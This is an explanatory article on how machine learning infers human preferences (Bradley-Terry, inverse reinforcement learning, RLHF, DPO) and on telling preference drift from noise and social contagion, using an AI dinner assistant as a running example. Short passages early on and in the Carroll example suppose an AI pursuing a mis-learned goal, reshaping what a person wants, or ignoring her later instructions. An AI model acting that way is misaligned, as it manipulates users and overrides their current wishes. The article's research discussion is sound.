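# Learning human preferences that change over time and are shaped by social influence

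## What a preference is and how machines learn one

Preference learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from evidence such as their choices or their answers to questions. Shopping and video sites use it to decide what to show, and AI companies use it to shape how chatbots reply. AI safety researchers use the term "value learning" for the wider project of having systems infer what people want from data instead of having programmers write it down in advance.

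Most current methods assume that a person's ranking of the options is fixed, independent of other people, and already formed before anyone asks about it. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but they are wrong often enough to cause trouble. In value learning, the system's estimate of what a person wants becomes the goal it pursues, so a mistake about the nature of preferences leads to a mistake in the goal. A more capable system only pursues the mistaken goal more effectively, and it may change what the person wants in the process.

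Suppose Alice has an AI assistant that orders her dinner and has to learn what she likes.

### Preference, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "Alice prefers noodles to salad". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it involves at least two options, so "Alice likes noodles" is not a preference in this sense.

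A utility function gives each option a number, with larger numbers for preferred options. If Alice prefers noodles to curry and curry to salad, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences just as well as 300, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. After Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, they came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a summary of it. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles to make the distances between the numbers meaningful too. If Alice is indifferent between getting curry for certain and a coin toss between noodles and salad, then the utility of curry is exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two.

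The summary exists only if the ranking is complete (Alice can compare any two dishes) and transitive (if she prefers noodles to curry and curry to salad, she prefers noodles to salad).

Computer scientists mostly work with a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome or action as it comes. The system adds up the rewards over time and looks for the behaviour with the largest total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method cannot represent wants that stretch over time, such as the desire to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the relevant history. For example, a reward that depends only on tonight's dish cannot express Alice's wish not to eat the same thing twice in a week.

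### Asking people and watching them

The assistant can ask Alice what she wants, which yields stated preferences, or infer it from what she orders, which yields revealed preferences. The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version of the theory, Alice finds noodles at least as good as salad if she ever picked noodles from a menu that also offered salad.

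The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) argues against the view that a preference is just the ranking implicit in someone's choices. Choices also depend on beliefs. If Alice orders the green curry because she thinks it is mild, her order reflects both that belief and a taste for mild food, and an observer cannot separate the two from the order alone. Choices can also reflect manners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely takes no dessert when the fruit basket holds one last apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. Anyone who inferred her taste in fruit from her first choice would be wrong.

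Asking people about their preferences also has problems. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the gap psychologists have long observed between what people say they prefer and what they do. For example, Alice may say she wants to eat less meat and then order a burger. Her order isn't obviously better evidence of her preferences than her statement, because she may have been short of money or trading one aim off against another.

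### The Bradley-Terry formula

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a usable method has to connect scores to probabilities. The standard way is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If noodles score 2 and salad scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so Alice should pick noodles over salad about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every dish's score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

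To learn preferences, a computer uses the formula in reverse, estimating scores from recorded choices. If Alice picked noodles on 73 evenings out of 100, the score gap that best fits her choices is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. With many dishes, the computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula doesn't include time, so the order of Alice's choices doesn't affect the fit. If she chose salad on the first 27 evenings and noodles on the next 73, the assistant would still predict that she wants salad about one night in four, though she may have given it up for good.

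The formula also requires preferences to be transitive. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. No three scores can represent this cycle. If the person always chooses this way, the best fit gives all three fruits the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

A version of this model for larger sets of options, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility. A single parameter determines where the modeled person's behavior falls in the range from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think random noise is the wrong way to model human imperfection, because people depart from their best option in systematic ways. For example, they are swayed by how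 somebody frames the choice or by a dislike of losses.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

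For Alice's assistant, the data would be her past orders and the alternatives available each night. An engineer describes every possible order by a few features, such as price, delivery time and spiciness, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm looks for weights under which the orders Alice placed score at least as high as the ones she passed over. If she regularly pays three pounds extra to eat half an hour sooner, speed gets a large weight relative to price. The assistant applies the weights to tonight's menus, including those from restaurants Alice has never tried, and orders whatever scores highest.

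Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any order history optimal. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. This could be because the shopper values an apple more than an orange, or because they value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

For some purposes this does no harm. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm could perform nearly as well as a human expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it might never recover that function. This guarantee is useful for copying a skill, but it helps Alice less because it concerns a single reward function, and if her tastes change, there is no longer a single function to measure performance against.

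### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some behaviour is easy to judge but hard to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without writing a reward function. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. While the program acted and produced clips, people compared them, taking three to five seconds per answer, and a neural network adjusted its scores to fit the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The program trained to raise the score that the network predicted. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

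That network is a reward model, a reward function estimated from human judgments. The team adjusted the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Predicted agreement therefore never rises above 95%. But the team still fitted the network to all the comparisons collected so far as if they came from a person whose wishes stayed the same. They chose a training algorithm that could cope with a changing reward because they expected the network's estimate of it to change.

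The method later moved to language models, where people know it as RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The usual recipe begins with a model that engineers have already trained on good examples of the task. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. A reward model learns from many thousands of such picks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

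average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly the second term counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a model that strays too far can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring replies.

For a dinner assistant, raters might see the request "something light, under fifteen pounds" and choose between two proposed orders. Training on their choices makes the assistant generally more likely to propose one sort of meal over another, including to Alice, who may never have rated anything.

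### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, DPO, that does not need a separate reward model. DPO uses the same data as RLHF, which is pairs of answers with the preferred one marked.

It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the reward comes out in terms of the probabilities:

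reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term takes a lot of computation to calculate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term is the same for both answers because they share a prompt, so it cancels. Training can then adjust the language model directly until the probabilities it gives to answers imply the choices people made.

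Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability that the assistant proposes noodles and halved the probability that it proposes salad. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.69, which the formula converts to a two-in-three chance that a person prefers noodles. If the raters chose noodles more often than that, training further raises the probability of noodles relative to salad.

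*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits direct preference optimization (DPO) with simpler and more stable training, because it removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning step. DPO still makes the same assumptions about people. It also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, which matters when a person's tastes have changed. If the model has mostly learned Alice's new tastes, the pairs it gets wrong are her old answers, so those get the most weight.

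### Where the assumptions fail

In describing both RLHF and DPO, Rafailov and colleagues assume that human choices come from a hidden reward function, r*(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The function has no variable for when a choice was made or who made it. They also treat the comparisons as a static dataset. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly assumes that one reward function explains a whole history of behaviour.

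In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user named Alice who, for health reasons, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. A reward function fitted to her whole history would show a moderate liking for both healthy food and fast food, which she may never have had. If the assistant instead learns a reward model at the start and then optimises it, it will keep acting on her earlier preferences, whatever she says later.

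Some economists would deny that Alice's preferences changed at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising are all compatible with stable underlying preferences, after accounting for changes in prices, incomes and information. This explanation fits if Alice gives up tuna after reading about mercury, since she wanted to be healthy all along and learned something about fish. It fits less well if she simply gets tired of tuna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that changes in belief can explain every case, including the way appetite varies with blood sugar. To apply Stigler and Becker's account, an assistant would also need a reward function that scores health and enjoyment, and a separate model of what Alice believes about each dish. Most designs don't provide this, and a system that learns from orders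 typically scores the dishes themselves.

The assumption that a preference belongs to one person fails in two ways. First, the data may come from a crowd. If 60% of raters like chilli and 40% can't stand it, the fitted score for chilli comes out 0.4 higher, and an assistant that always picks the top score sends chilli to everybody. Second, Alice's own wants involve other people. She orders vegetarian when her sister visits, and she may have taken up ramen because her colleagues did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate cases where someone follows a norm for convenience from cases where concern for others is part of what the person wants. If Alice would be unhappy to see her sister go without, that concern is part of her preference, and removing the sister from the data does not show more accurately what Alice wants.

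The remaining idea is that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. If someone asks Alice whether she would rather have Georgian dumplings or a Burmese tea-leaf salad, neither of which she has tried, she will probably name one. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people often construct a preference when asked for it, influenced by the setting and the wording. On that view, Alice may choose one dish from a menu sorted by calories and another from the same menu sorted by price, and the database stores whichever choice she happened to make. Sometimes people have no preference at all. The clip-comparison study by Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, and then left those pairs out of the data. That is reasonable for robots, but it means that the reward model ranks clips even where the person had no ranking.

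How much of this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also think it reasonable to treat preferences as fixed and private when a system deals with someone only briefly. These simplifications suit an assistant choosing Alice's dinner tonight much better than one that chooses her meals for ten years and decides which restaurants she hears about.

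## Telling a changed preference from an inconsistent answer

Over ten years, Alice's assistant will offer her the same choice many times, and she won't always choose the same way. Suppose she picks noodles over curry on Monday and curry over noodles on Thursday. Whether the assistant should now assume she prefers curry depends on why her answers differ.

Alice's switch from noodles to curry has at least four possible explanations. She may have made a random error, such as misreading the menu. She may have been in a temporary state, such as wanting something hot because Thursday was cold. She may have had no preference between the two dishes until the question came up, and formed one from whatever she noticed first. Or she may have developed a lasting preference for curry over noodles. Only the last is preference drift, a real change over time in what she wants.

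Random errors cancel out if the assistant averages enough of Alice's answers. If something temporary, such as the weather, affected an answer, the assistant needs to know about it to account for its effect. If the wording of the question produced the answer, averaging more answers to the same wording reproduces the effect. If her taste has drifted, averaging in her old answers makes the estimate of her current taste worse.

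People often give inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) reports that repeated choices between gambles are consistent about 75–85% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

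Clear cases of lasting change are harder to find. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one annotator who rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. The researchers looked at the images whose ratings differed and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors of representation. This is plausibly drift, but the evidence comes from one person and depends on the researchers' interpretation of the images.

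### Passing states and present bias

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and sexual arousal change how patient people are and how they evaluate risks. These effects wear off. If Alice orders twice as much food when she is hungry, her usual preference for dinner size has not changed.

Present bias is a related effect that can occur without a change of mood. People give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, so their ranking of two options can reverse as the moment of choice approaches. Economists often model this by counting immediate benefits in full and multiplying every later benefit by the same fraction.

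Suppose that fraction is one half for Alice. A burger on Friday gives her 6 units of enjoyment that evening. A salad gives her 2 units that evening and 6 units of better health later. On Monday both meals are in the future, so she values the burger at 3 and the salad at 4, and plans to have the salad. On Friday the burger is worth its full 6, while the salad is worth 2 plus half of 6, which is 5. She orders the burger, and next Monday she will plan on salad again.

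Alice's values don't change between Monday and Friday. An assistant that records only "salad" and "burger" will treat her choices as erratic, and one that always trusts the latest answer will revise its estimate of her preferences twice a week. If the assistant also records how long before the meal she chose, it can predict her answers. Present bias may also explain why the user in the example by Carroll and colleagues reverses her own instruction about unhealthy food.

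### Preferences formed by the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Typically they chose the gamble with a good chance of a small win, but put the higher price on the one with a small chance of a large win. Slovic later argued that people construct their answers from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time (recounted in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Choosing and pricing bring different considerations to mind.

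In the best-known demonstration with ordinary goods, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003). The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer would count, so the students might have to buy a product. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

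The students may not have known what the keyboards were worth, so the researchers ran an experiment to rule out ignorance. They had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for further noises. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, though both groups knew what the noise was like.

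The usual size of such effects is less certain. When three economists reported that they had failed to replicate the result, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new data were consistent with the original. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of arbitrary numbers and prices. According to Maniadis's summary, the overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies.

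In the keyboard experiment, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lesser one, whatever their digits. This is some good news for preference learning, because the Bradley-Terry formula works from comparisons, and the order of the products wasn't arbitrary even though the prices were. But these were easy comparisons within one kind of product, so the result doesn't show that people have a settled ranking of wine against chocolates.

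Ariely and colleagues also give a reason not to rely too much on consistency. People remember their earlier choices and try to make later ones fit. If Alice once agrees, more or less at random, that fifteen pounds is a fair price for dinner, she may stick to that price for years. Her answers would then be stable, even though the first question created the preference they express.

The same problems appear in data for training chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where one person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no opinion to report. They classed another 32% as preferences constructed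 on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54, and a reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like confusion about the task.

These percentages depend on the team's judgement about which exchanges anyone could have an opinion on. Their scheme also has no category for a person who changed their mind, so it could not have detected drift.

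### The kidney studies

To study change directly, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions on many occasions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, where participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as their dependents, their drinking and the years of life they stood to gain.

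The team ran two studies and analysed data from 19 and 52 people. Each person could complete ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. The team measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%.

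In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% on the three easy comparisons and 86–88% on the three hard ones. Of the 52 people, 47 changed at least one answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes, since on one hard comparison people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 did so in all five. The sessions were about two days apart, and each again contained 60 comparisons, now between patients with eight features. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In two of these six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient, and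 in the hardest two, four favoured each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

The team also wanted to know whether people's way of deciding had changed. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 answers and used it to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models, correcting for chance:

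model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Splitting people at the median on answer stability and on model stability gave four groups. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on few features from the start, and relied more on their favourite one as the sessions went on. Another 49 people, with stable answers but less stable models, started with a broader focus and also narrowed it over time. The 55 people with varying answers but stable models used many features throughout. The largest group, 153 people, was unstable on both measures, and the estimated importance of each feature shifted a lot from session to session.

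Algorithms predicted the unstable people's answers less accurately. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and tested it on held-back answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. With a GPT-2 language model trained on everybody's answers together, the difference was 5 points, though that model made more errors than the neural network for all four groups.

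### What a person with fixed priorities would do

Keswani and colleagues argue that unstable answers reflect people's mental processes and are not just random noise. People changed their answers more often when they found a comparison difficult, considered many features, or deliberated longer. The argument may well be right, but it doesn't follow that anyone's preferences changed.

Suppose Alice joins the study with priorities that never change, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If she scores one patient 0.5 higher than the other, she picks that patient with probability 0.62. If she answers the same comparison twice, independently, her answers differ with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47%. If the gap between the scores is 3, they differ only about 9% of the time. So she changes her answer much more often on hard comparisons, where the scores are close, even though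 her priorities stay the same.

The formula can also produce the 6–20% rates in the study. Alice would depart from her usual answer 20% of the time with a gap of about 1.4, and 6% of the time with a gap of about 2.75. People with fixed priorities and ordinary score gaps could therefore have given answers that varied as much as those in the study.

We would expect the link with difficulty on this account, because the team defined a difficult comparison as one where the person's estimated scores for the two patients are close. Under that definition, a careless person would appear to find everything difficult, because careless answers shrink the fitted weights towards zero, which also shrinks the gaps between scores. Erratic answers can also make someone appear to use many features, since the fitted model will give some weight to features the person ignores. People plausibly deliberate longer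 over close calls whether or not their preferences are changing.

Boerstler and colleagues mention that a person may also answer differently because they are indifferent. If Alice thinks two patients have equally strong claims, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow while following the same policy. The researchers add that the patients are not indifferent, so a hospital still has to decide what to do in such cases.

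Comparisons between session models need similar care. In the 2024 study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues compared this with a simulated person who applied a fixed list of rules without error, and whose session models agreed about 88% of the time. They took the difference as evidence that real people change how they decide. But random errors alone would make a real person's session models agree less, even if that person's priorities stayed fixed. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with fixed priorities who makes as many errors as the participant does.

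The same study found that people agreed with themselves across sessions only five to seven percentage points more than they agreed with other people. This gap understates how distinct each person's preferences were, because the team compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions. Models fitted to less data are less precise, which lowers people's apparent agreement with themselves.

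In the 2025 study, the correlation between session number and "model shift" was 0.74 for the group that was unstable on both measures. This is an artefact of how model shift is defined, as a running total of the squared changes in feature importance from one session to the next. Squares are never negative, so the total never falls, even for a person whose estimated priorities only fluctuate around a fixed point.

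### Asking twice in one session

Researchers can separate errors from changed preferences by asking people the same question twice in a short session. This method assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within the session, so if they answer the question both ways, one of the answers must be an error. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used it with 22 people who chose between gambles in 30 sessions, with every choice appearing twice per session. His method builds on one that Lichtenstein and Slovic used to test whether the preference reversals they found were real or due to error.

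Say a person gives the wrong answer with probability e. Two answers in the same session differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is 10%, they differ 18% of the time. Answers from different sessions should also differ 18% of the time if the person's preference never changes. If they differ 30% of the time instead, errors can't account for the extra 12 points, and by the same arithmetic the true preference must have been different in about 19% of the pairs of sessions.

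Fourteen of Birnbaum's 22 participants showed evidence of changing true preferences. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often the further apart the sessions were, and this trend was statistically significant for 14. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan model such people as having preferences that drift gradually while their answers also contain random errors. So drift and noise can both occur in the same person over the same few weeks.

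Memory can bias this method. If people recall what they answered ten minutes ago and repeat it, errors will seem rarer than they are, and changes of preference more common. Birnbaum mixed the repeated choices in with many others to make this less likely. Extra disagreement between sessions could also reflect a passing mood rather than a lasting change. Looking at how disagreement depends on time helps distinguish the two.

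| Reason for a different answer | Two answers in one session | Answers from different sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Differ at some steady rate | Differ at the same rate, however far apart the sessions are |
| Passing state | Rarely differ, since the state usually lasts through the session | Differ more, but without a lasting trend |
| Preference formed during questioning | May differ early on, or when the wording changes | Differ mostly between the first session and later ones |
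| Lasting change | Rarely differ | Differ more as the time between sessions grows |

These are tendencies, and real data can mix all four. In the 2025 kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). If Alice had fixed priorities and a constant error rate, models from sessions eight days apart should agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. The decline is therefore better evidence of change than the higher rate of changed answers on hard cases.

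This is still weak evidence. A correlation of −0.12 means that elapsed time accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in agreement. The result is statistically significant because there were roughly 2,700 pairs of sessions, but many pairs came from the same person and so were not independent. The analysis also pooled all participants. If people who left longer gaps between sessions were also less careful, the correlation could be negative even if nobody's priorities changed.

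Rising prediction error is similar. For people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on their first session did worse on later questions, as did models trained on the third and fourth sessions. The rise was small. In the team's regression, error rose by about four percentage points between the first ten questions after session one and the end of session five, compared with about two points for the most stable group. The 16-point difference between these groups doesn't measure change over time. It is also partly circular, because the team used the same answers to sort people into groups and to show that the unstable ones were hard to predict.

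A real trend in someone's answers may not reflect a change in their values, because people also get better at a task or tire of it. In *Risky Decision Making* (2016), an experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues, participants sometimes chose a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative, but did so less often as the study went on. Presumably they had always wanted the better gamble and had learned to spot it. Keswani and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been working out what mattered to them, or may have been saving effort after hundreds of similar questions. They think choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

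Existing data could help distinguish changed preferences from inconsistent answers. Both the 2025 study and the larger of the 2024 studies presented each repeated comparison twice per session, as Birnbaum's method requires. Neither paper compares how often answers differed within a session with how often they differed between sessions. If the two rates were equal, random error would be enough to explain the changed answers.

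### Discarding inconsistent answers

Designers often have to act before anyone knows why a person's answers changed, and they commonly treat inconsistency as noise. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes a system for learning how people want robots to behave in social situations. Each participant answers 20 of the 1,800 questions more than once. When the system combines everyone's preferences, it gives more weight to participants whose repeated answers are more consistent. This reduces the influence of people who click at random, but also of people who changed their minds after thinking a question over.

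Removing inconsistent people can also change the overall verdict. In a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot would be, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters made the remaining group stricter and reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

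Another option is to keep the participants but drop their close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on pairs where the person had found one answer much better, because milder preferences were so unreliable. This makes the test cleaner, but as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls contain the most information about where a person draws the line. If Alice always picks noodles over liver, the assistant learns little from asking again. It learns more from her choice between noodles and curry, where her answers are least reliable.

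## How preferences spread from person to person

When Alice can't decide between noodles and curry, she may order whatever her colleagues are having. This is social contagion, in which a preference spreads because people see or hear what others prefer. It can decide a single choice between options someone likes about equally, and over months it can give them a taste they would not otherwise have had.

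One reason people follow others is to learn from them. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that major record labels put out about 6,500 albums in a single year. Nobody can try them all, so people treat popularity as a sign of quality. If Alice copies her colleagues because she assumes they know which dishes are good, she should stop once she has tried both herself.

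People also follow others to fit in. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right one. Someone who conforms may choose differently in private, so Alice might order noodles at the office and curry at home.

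Finally, some choices are worth more when others make them too. Salganik and Watts mention music, which gives friends something to talk about. A hotpot is only worth ordering if others at the table will share it. If Alice's colleagues stop liking hotpot, she will stop ordering it, even though what she values hasn't changed.

All of these lead to imitation. Salganik and Watts think a researcher studying a crowd may need to know only that, but an assistant ordering for Alice alone on a Sunday needs to know more.

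### Contagion, similarity and shared circumstances

Friends often like the same things, but this doesn't show that one influenced the other. Suppose Alice and her friend Ben both eat a lot of ramen. Ben may have passed the taste on to her. Or they may have become friends because both enjoy trying new food, which would be an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or a cheap ramen shop may have opened under their office, which would have affected them both even if they had never met.

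The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 why data on groups often cannot separate these explanations. He called this the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who doesn't understand mirrors cannot tell which moves the other.

Suppose the number of ramen dinners a person eats each month follows this rule:

dinners = a + b × (group's average dinners) + c × (own years in Japan) + d × (group's average years in Japan)

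Here b is the strength of contagion, and d covers other effects of the group's background, such as more ramen shops nearby. The same rule applies to every member, so the group's average dinners depend on its average years in Japan. Substituting that in gives

dinners = constant + c × (own years) + ((bc + d) / (1 − b)) × (group's average years)

The data determine the fraction, but not b and d separately. For example, if c is 1, the fraction equals 1 both when contagion is strong and there is no other group effect (b = 0.5, d = 0) and when there is no contagion (b = 0, d = 1). Researchers can sometimes separate b from d with extra information, such as who knows whom within the group, but their conclusion then depends on that information being right.

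Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that knowing who did something first is generally not enough to identify influence when people choose their friends for traits that nobody recorded. Suppose half of people are adventurous eaters, who have a 40% chance of having ramen in any given month, and the other half have a 10% chance. Friends are always of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. If Ben had ramen last month, he is probably adventurous, so his friend Alice probably is too, and her chance of having it this month is 34%. If he didn't, her chance is 22%. Even among people who had no ramen themselves last month, the chance is 32% if their friend had it and 19% if not, a gap that an analyst could mistake for influence.

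Randomisation solves this. If researchers choose at random who sees other people's choices, those who see them will on average have similar friends, upbringings and local restaurants to those who don't. Any difference in behaviour beyond chance then comes from what they saw. But it is much easier to randomise a number on a web page than a friendship, so the best evidence is about how people respond to strangers' choices.

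### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors rated each song they played and then chose whether to download it. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately, so the researchers could compare eight runs of the same market.

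They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top in the eight worlds.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's share of downloads in two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. For example, a song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another has a difference of six percentage points.

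Success was more unequal and less predictable when visitors could see download counts, and both effects were larger in the second experiment. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recomputed the figures in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. The Gini coefficient was about 0.19 when people chose independently. Showing the counts raised it by 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second.

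A song's appeal, measured by its share in the independent group, still correlated with its success in the eight worlds, at 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.56 in the second. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the choices of the first 30 visitors to a world predicted the choices of everyone after them. Early choices were a poor predictor in the first experiment (correlation 0.32), but in the second they were a better predictor (0.72) than the songs' independent appeal. Visitors in the second experiment downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each, so 30 of them would have made about 42 downloads, fewer than one per song. A lead of one or two downloads could therefore put a song near the top of the list.

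Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to an experiment. The share of women rose from 36% in the first to 74% in the second, probably because the researchers recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers. Hashemi and colleagues found that people in the independent group strongly favoured songs near the top of the column, even though the order was random. Some of the extra inequality in the second experiment therefore reflects where people looked rather than their trust in other people's judgement.

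The counts also don't separate the songs people tried from the songs they liked. The median visitor played one song, and somebody who never played a song hasn't rejected it. The Music Lab is therefore stronger evidence that choices spread from person to person than that tastes do.

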